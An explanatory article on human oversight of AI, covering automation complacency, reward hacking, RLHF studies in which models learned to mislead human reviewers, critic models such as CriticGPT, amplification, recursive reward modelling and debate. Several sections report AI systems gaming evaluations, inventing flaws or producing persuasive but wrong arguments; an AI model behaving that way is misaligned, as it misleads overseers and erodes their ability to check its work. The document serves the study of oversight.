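# Scalable oversight and automation complacency: can people stay in control of AI decisions?

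## What does it take for a person to be in control of an AI's decisions?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who can change what the system does or undo its effects. Developers rely on it when they train AI models, companies rely on it when they use them, and laws increasingly require it. Two fields of research help explain whether it works. Research on scalable oversight develops methods that let people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. Research on automation complacency studies people's tendency to check a machine less than its failures warrant, typically after it has performed well for a while. An overseer who relies on AI help may stop checking that help too. The help could therefore improve the overseer's judgement, or only make the overseer more confident in approving what the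 system does.

Suppose a software engineer is reviewing a pull request that an AI agent wrote. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a reviewer must approve before it joins a shared codebase. This one is three thousand lines long, the automated tests pass, the summary at the top is clear, and eleven more requests are waiting. The engineer can lose control of the decision if she can't tell whether the code is right, or if she could tell but doesn't check.

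Code that passes its tests may still be wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from a benchmark that normally uses an automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected many that the grader passed. Their own verdicts were also noisy, as they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged.

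Evidence on whether people skip checking AI's work is more indirect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but the load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), pull requests that people made with AI received significantly less feedback than those people made alone, and contributors who had written little of the code before got faster approval and lighter reviews than core members. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was cleaner, so this does not prove that they stopped reading, although one would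 expect them to check newcomers' changes more closely.

The two failures need different remedies. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the AI's decision is right needs better evidence or help interpreting it, but the same help may make a reviewer who is not checking the AI's decisions even less likely to check them.

### Approving, monitoring and setting goals

People exercise judgement over an AI system at two stages. During training, their ratings of outputs shape what the system learns to produce. Once the system is in use, people review its outputs or answer approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse an action an AI agent is about to take.

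Oversight of an AI in use can be tight or loose. Under the tightest arrangement, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. An engineer who reviews an AI's pull requests works this way, and her workload grows with every request the AI produces. Monitoring is looser: the system acts on its own unless the person watching it steps in, as a safety driver can in a self-driving test car. In an even looser arrangement, a person sets goals and limits, lets the system run, and later reviews aggregate results such as defect rates or complaint numbers. Nobody sees individual decisions before they take effect, but the results may reveal a pattern of errors that no single case would.

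Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count it as oversight when a person intervenes while a system runs, reverses a faulty decision or adjusts the system's parameters, since each is a way to influence the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), focuses on real-time oversight because it is the last chance to stop an output before it does harm.

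### Four conditions for effective oversight

Putting a person into any oversight arrangement guarantees little. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met, each to a degree that suits the setting. The overseer must have causal power, meaning that some available action would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning that they know the risk exists and which action would help. They must also have the self-control to choose that action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do so.

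Causal power means power to change the outcome. A person lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the organisation ignores their objections by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, according to the EDPS. A lack of power may also affect how people see their own role. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

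Epistemic access means knowing the relevant facts about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would do. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but must know enough to act. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers counted on oncologists to catch the errors, but according to the EDPS, many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

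Self-control includes both being free to decide and keeping one's mind on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. In a real case in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone.

A person can lack fitting intentions without meaning any harm. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice. But management set targets that rewarded the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

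The EDPS adopts these four conditions but changes the third to "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stays closer to the original by keeping the requirement that the person remain attentive. An engineer who has full authority to reject a pull request but can no longer concentrate by late afternoon would meet the EDPS's condition but not the original one.

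Automation complacency means checking a machine's output too little, and it undermines the third condition, command of one's own attention. Researchers often discuss it together with automation bias, which means giving the output too much weight, either by following wrong advice or by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. The engineer shows automation bias if she notices a doubtful line but lets it through because an AI reviewer found no issues. She is complacent if she approves the request without opening the file because the last forty were fine. In practice the two overlap. Sterz and colleagues treat automation bias as something that grows with a machine's reliability, and they describe how a long spell without bad consequences can lead to what earlier psychologists called "learned carelessness". By their analysis, automation bias damages knowledge, self-control and intentions,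 but not causal power. The approve and reject buttons still work, so the arrangement looks sound from outside.

People sometimes accept AI output when it is wrong (over-reliance), but they also sometimes reject or ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). A reviewer who overrides a correct system makes the result worse.

Scalable oversight addresses a different condition for control, the overseer's access to the facts. Its methods are meant to show overseers what they would miss if they read without help, but the methods do not by themselves make anyone pay attention.

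### From scarce time to missing ability

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explained the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to reward something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so training must rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. But a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward without cleaning, by switching off its vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through.

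In reward hacking, a system learns to score well by exploiting errors in the evaluation instead of doing the task well. Amodei and colleagues link one source of it to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but if its designers reward bleach use, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. A decade later, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as a notable development that models have exploited loopholes in evaluations more often since the previous edition.

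In 2016, researchers treated scalable oversight as a problem of limited human time. One proposal was to let the system see its true reward in only a small fraction of cases and learn which easily obtained signals predict it, and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, in which case more time might not help. Some researchers at Google DeepMind, including Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also suggest overseeing a very large number of outputs.

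The second meaning, which applies to the engineer's queue, has been studied less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which compares the 2016 and 2022 definitions, reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments, and no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

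### What happens when approval is the target

Human approval is the usual easy-to-collect signal for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's outputs. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgements as scores, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that this procedure conflates: R*, whether the output is correct; R-human, whether a person with limited time approves it; and R-train, the score used in training. If R-train favours confident or well-phrased arguments because people are swayed by them, training to increase it can raise R-human while R* stays the same.

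Wen and colleagues tested this on small models of the time, with about seven billion parameters. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering models against two different reward models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a stand-in they chose because their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After RLHF, the models' correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but reviewers approved and misjudged their output more often.

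| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, percentage points | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model of general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance because the trained model's outputs were harder to judge. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. Complacency does not explain the result, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained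 model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on R* instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model was trained on passages cut so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Neither model could learn to favour the truth, so training could only make answers more persuasive. When they used full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one set-up they re-ran, and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they shortened the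 passages again but kept the newer model, although accuracy fell close to chance, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters cannot read long documents either. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but a weaker reason to hide it from the model that had to answer. The experiment is best read as showing what RLHF can do when answers are evaluated without access to the facts, and its effect sizes probably overstate the danger in a well-built pipeline.

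A later paper, using a different approach, also supports this conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased the frequency of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

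## How do amplification and recursive reward modelling help people judge work that is beyond them?

A person who can't judge a large piece of work may still be able to judge small parts of it, and two methods from late 2018 try to make use of this. In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of an AI model answer a question together, and the model then learns to give the same answer alone. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to help evaluate harder tasks.

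### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted a way to train models on tasks such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. People's own judgements of the designs may be poor, and learning from how real systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new result. Their method trains a model, X, with the help of a human expert, H. Each cycle has four steps:

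1. H takes a question and thinks of a smaller one that would help to answer it, such as what each transit design would cost.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict that final answer from the original question alone.

The cycle then repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H has to work unaided, and X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns to answer those too. X keeps improving as long as H and several copies of X together do at least a little better than one copy alone. If every question splits into two, then after ten cycles a single answer draws on the answers to about a thousand small questions.

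*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a process in which a person answers questions with access to a model, and the model is repeatedly trained to imitate the person's answers. The person need not be there every time. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and used it in the person's place to generate the training data.

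In their experiments, H was a short program instead of a person, and the tasks were five puzzles with known answers. One puzzle gave a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would end up after many shuffles. The program split this into where the item would be after half the shuffles, and where it would go from there in the other half. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model that received the correct answers. The program demonstrated between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. The cycle can therefore work without anyone supplying the final answers, at least when the splits are sound. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

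### Recursive reward modelling

Ordinary reward modelling, the basis of RLHF, needs people who can tell good outcomes from bad ones. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list cases where people can't, such as machine code, a large corporate network, or the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They propose training a first agent on a task that people can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps people evaluate the work of a second, more general agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. An assisting agent might summarise data, supply background information or solve a sub-problem assigned by the person. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, people could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

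The method depends on the premise that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. In mathematics, for example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Leike and colleagues point out that if the output is only "yes" or "no", however, checking it can be as hard as answering the question. They argue that the premise holds again if the agent must also explain its answer. An explanation does help a person who can check its steps, but in the experiment of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, RLHF made arguments for wrong answers more convincing, and such arguments can mislead a person who can't check them.

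### One book, judged both ways

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, and both methods use the same recursion. In amplification, the person and the assistants produce an answer and the model learns to imitate it. In recursive reward modelling, the agent produces the work, the person and the assistants score it, and the agent trains to raise its score. An agent trained on scores may find solutions the team would never have thought of, whereas a model that imitates the team can't get far ahead of it in any one cycle. But training on scores also leaves the agent open to reward hacking.

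Suppose an editor must judge whether a one-page summary of a long novel is accurate and complete, but she has no time to read the novel. She divides the novel into sixteen parts.

With amplification, the editor first checks the summary against single parts, which she can read, and the model learns to do the same. She then asks copies of the model about two neighbouring parts and combines their verdicts, and the model learns to give the combined verdict in a single step. After four such doublings, the model can give a verdict on the whole novel, though the editor has read only some single parts and many pairs of verdicts.

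With recursive reward modelling, an agent writes summaries of novels and an editor judges them. She first trains an assistant to list the events in one part of a novel and point out claims that the text contradicts, and she grades its output by reading that part. She then uses the assistant's lists and objections to compare summaries of the whole novel. A reward model learns from her choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The summarising agent could later help her evaluate another agent that writes novels.

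### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their GPT-3 family models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. A fixed program split each book into passages for the model to summarise, then joined several summaries at a time for it to summarise again, until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. The researchers regard this as both amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task and recursive reward modelling, because the earlier summaries help people evaluate the later ones.

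The people who gave this feedback judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the bottom level was itself a set of summaries. The researchers estimate that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over fifty times as much per example.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which the models could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored five, marks that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's and often read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books scored lower than its work on any of the smaller steps.

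One mistake involved a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The model had only that passage and summarised the request as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is for a dance. A person who checked the summary against the same passage could easily have approved it.

Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up to summarise it. But a person who has to judge the summary without reading the novel still needs some way to divide the work.

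### Critics that point out flaws

Researchers at OpenAI next tried a simpler kind of help, giving the overseer a list of possible flaws without dividing the work into parts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write short summaries that answer questions about a text, and to criticise such summaries. When asked to find as many flaws as they could, people given eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more than people working alone.

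Some of those extra flaws might have been invented, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. So the help increased valid and invalid criticisms in about the same proportion.

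Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models were better at both, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap was closing. Models may therefore have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out, and the reviewer can act only on flaws that the critic describes or that she finds herself.

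In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. To train their critic, CriticGPT, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF.

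Raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The models also caught many more of the inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they made fewer comments than the models, and some lacked knowledge of the particular software library.

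The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased towards CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, rated by reviewers who had read its objections. It still suggests that the original reviewers missed many real problems.

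CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving more or less credit for length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critique wrote far more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

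Jain and colleagues point out, however, that human-AI teams using CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. The teams' reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's, and the human reviewers mainly helped by removing false claims. This works only if reviewers check the claims, and they sometimes defer to the AI instead.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critics help to train better models, because doing so was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help. They also used short programs, while the AI-written pull requests that engineers now review can span many files.

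### Critics of critics

If a critic can invent flaws, its critiques need checking too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how a model being trained to grade mathematical proofs can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the reasons for it. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. *CAPE* (2025), which uses a similar check, reports that the share of invented problems fell from 19% to 4%.

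Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether people also find it easier to judge a critique than the work itself. Their 32 participants answered exam questions, judged pairs of answers, judged pairs of those judgements, and then judged pairs of those in turn. The researchers first had people judge other people's work, and then had people judge the work of AI models on questions too hard for most of them.

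| Whose work people judged | Correct when answering alone | When judging answers | When judging critiques | When judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's, maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| A smaller AI model's, harder maths | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| A larger AI model's, harder maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| A smaller AI model's, English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

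Part of the gain in the first row comes from the extra work at each level. A majority vote among seven people's separate answers, which takes about as much effort as the last level, was right 85.9% of the time. When people judged people, the additional levels still did better than the vote. When they judged AI, most of the improvement came from simply seeing the AI's answers, and the last level brought none. The drops in the last column are small, about one to three questions in a set of 64. On the English questions, people's confidence rose slightly at that level even though their accuracy fell.

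A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model that solved 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems criticised the answers of a larger model that solved 71.7%. The larger model then revised its answers and solved 75%, a gain of two problems. With a different pair of models, the score on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of these gains may come from having a second attempt, because the comparison did not include a model that revised its work without a critique. Misleading critiques reduced the benefit, and in one case the model performed slightly worse than it did with no critique. When Jin and colleagues later used critiques for training, they kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, which an overseer could not do without knowing which answers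 were correct.

### Can people split hard questions?

Amplification requires questions that can be split into parts someone can answer separately. Fact-checking is one task that can be split this way. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and then rates the whole sentence. Novels are harder to split, because a detail in a mystery may matter only because of something two hundred pages later. Giving the model summaries of the earlier text as background helps with this only if those summaries kept the detail. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also disappear, as Wu and colleagues describe, because no single sign of it is important enough for a chapter summary.

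Splitting a task can also add work without improving the answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) found that a model that planned subtasks and then did them got 92.3% right, against 93.2% for one that reasoned step by step. The planning model used about six times as much text. We can infer little from this about problems too large for one attempt, but it suggests that splitting is worth doing only when the undivided task is too hard.

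In recursive reward modelling, the person splits up the evaluation instead of the task. This is dangerous if the split misses some aspect of the work, because the agent can then do anything with that aspect that raises its score elsewhere. For example, an editor who checks summaries only for accuracy may get accurate summaries that leave out the ending. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it has missed.

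*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people can't keep splitting tasks as the tasks become more complex, and proposes training a stronger AI to break them into pieces that a human-level AI can judge. This saves human effort, but the AI being overseen then also determines which questions its overseers ask. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the possible answers, rather than the task, among experts. Each expert only rules out answers within their own field, as a cardiologist might say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is.

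Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that determining which tasks people can usefully split was an open problem, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as one.

### Do the errors add up?

The verdicts on the editor's sixteen parts form a binary tree of 31 nodes, with 16 verdicts on single parts at the bottom, then 8, 4 and 2 combined verdicts, and the final verdict at the top. If each node has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, and any error makes the final verdict wrong, the final verdict is right with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%. With two more levels, the tree has 127 nodes and the probability drops to about 28%.

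There is some evidence of this effect in practice. In the shuffling puzzle of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, and Wu and colleagues saw errors compound on the way up their trees of summaries. But one mistake does not always ruin the final answer. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) found that mistakes in sub-problems often carried over to the final answer, although the step that combined the results sometimes corrected them. For example, an editor combining chapter summaries will suspect a mistake if a character dies in chapter three and marries in chapter nine.

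Repeating each step and taking a vote can reduce errors much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, and their system made every one of them correctly. It gave each move to separate calls to a language model and accepted an answer once it led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

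pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99% and an answer must lead by two votes, each node in the editor's tree would be right 99.99% of the time, and the final verdict would be right 99.7% of the time.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. If copies of a model are right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of two votes lowers their accuracy to 31%, and requiring a lead of five lowers it to 12%. *LEAD* (2026) found this kind of failure in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the model kept making the same mistakes on a few hard steps and extra votes did not help. Misreading the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* may be an error of this type, since any copy that sees only the passage could misread it in the same way. The Towers of Hanoi also came with its steps already defined, unlike the plot of a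 novel.

Critics can also help catch mistakes. If a critic detected 80% of the wrong nodes in the editor's tree and a person corrected them, the final verdict would be right about 94% of the time. But if the critic also flagged 5% of the correct nodes, it would raise about six false alarms for every real one, because so few nodes are wrong. The person handling the alarms would have to keep taking them seriously after a long run of false ones.

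### How much of it has a person seen?

In both methods, the person's share of the work shrinks as the model improves. In amplification, she first answers questions herself, then splits them and combines the answers, and eventually a model may do this for her. After training, X answers alone without splitting the question. It may reach its answers in a completely different way, so there is no tree of sub-questions to inspect. In the design of Christiano and colleagues, only X, the system being overseen, processes the entire document, while the person sees only small pieces of it.

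Leike and colleagues expect the same shift in recursive reward modelling. At each level, the user does less of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to assistants she has come to trust. Leike and colleagues do not settle whether small mistakes in one assistant lead to larger ones in the next agent.

In the experiments with people, what the reviewers had read varied widely:

| Study and stage | What people judged | What they had in front of them |
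|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, training, lowest level | Summary of a passage | The passage |
| Wu and colleagues, training, higher levels | Summary of several summaries | Those summaries |
| Wu and colleagues, final test | Summary of a book | The whole book, which they had read |
| Saunders and colleagues, with help | Summary of one topic in a text | The text, of which they read as much as they needed, and AI critiques |
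| McAleese and colleagues, with help | A short program | The program and an AI critique |

Wu and colleagues aimed to make each summary five to ten times shorter than its source, so after two rounds of summarizing, a person judges the next summary against a text 25 to 100 times shorter than the original. The researchers know how good the book summaries were only because they paid people to read 40 books. That test would not be available for work that nobody can evaluate as a whole.

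The editor at the top of the sixteen-part tree reads two verdicts and combines them. She never looks at the 28 nodes below those two, and if each node is 99% accurate, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of them is wrong. If she keeps the tree, she can trace a suspicious claim back to the page it came from, which Wu and colleagues count among the advantages of splitting the task. But it is hard to know where to look. If one node is wrong and she checks five at random, she has a 16% chance of finding it. Debate is meant to improve those odds by having a second AI dispute the first one's answer, so that the person needs to examine only the branch on which the two AIs disagree.

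## Why should a debate between two AIs help a weaker judge find the truth?

An AI critic that reports a flaw in a summary of a novel may have invented it, and an editor with no time to read the novel must decide whether to believe the critic. In a debate, the AI that wrote the summary can defend it and the critic can reply. They continue until the dispute is narrow enough for the editor to settle herself, such as whether a certain sentence appears on a certain page.

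### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with the following rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
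5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to win.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not for others.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the second, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped after any of the first three statements, the traveller might have picked the wrong place. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the traveller's mind.

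A full comparison of the two places would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in February. The debate leaves these out because each debater gives only the strongest reply available. If every statement had ten possible replies, a debate of six statements would follow one path out of a million. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, and the result is evidence of how good the moves were.

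As in RLHF, the debaters train to win a person's approval, which gives them a reason to be persuasive instead of correct. Debate guards against this by rewarding each debater for exposing the other's misleading statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance to score it, and debaters who shared a reward could agree on a consistent false story.

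Their one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, one side argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images when the dishonest side had to name its digit at the start, but on only 74.4% when the dishonest side could change its answer during the game. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the experiment tested selective evidence and not false statements.

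### How much could a limited judge decide?

Irving and colleagues also studied the game mathematically, using the classes into which computer scientists sort problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting a huge collection of objects that are each easy to check.

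For the proof, a polynomial-time program, H, takes the place of the human judge. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. If H answers questions by itself, it can handle the problems in P. If one AI proposes a solution and H checks it, they can handle NP. With an opponent, Alice wins only if she can make some statement x such that every possible reply y still leaves H on her side. For a question q, this condition is

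∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement" and another "for every reply". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE with a judge that needs only polynomial time.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits that range again, and each time Bob picks the half with the false count:

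| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the false count elsewhere, but if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. For the roughly one trillion numbers below 2⁴⁰, the debate would take 40 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

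Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real debater has, and a judge who always gets the last step right.

### Checking a single step

The prime-counting debate takes one round for each halving. Cross-examination reaches the disputed step in a single move:

1. Alice carries out the entire computation and writes down the result of every step.
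2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that, he alleges, does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and if it is right, Alice wins.

If every step followed correctly from its inputs, Alice's final answer would be correct. So if her answer is false, at least one step must be faulty, even if she spreads the mistake over many steps, and Bob only has to find one.

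Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, then Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs. The total is at most

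log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) therefore requires 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and one of about a billion gates (2³⁰) requires only 33.

The same paper also analyses a debate in which the two sides trace the circuit back from its output, one gate at a time, and the judge reads every move. The judge reads up to one bit more than the number of layers, or up to 1,001 bits if the million gates formed a thousand layers.

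More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read about 20 bits.

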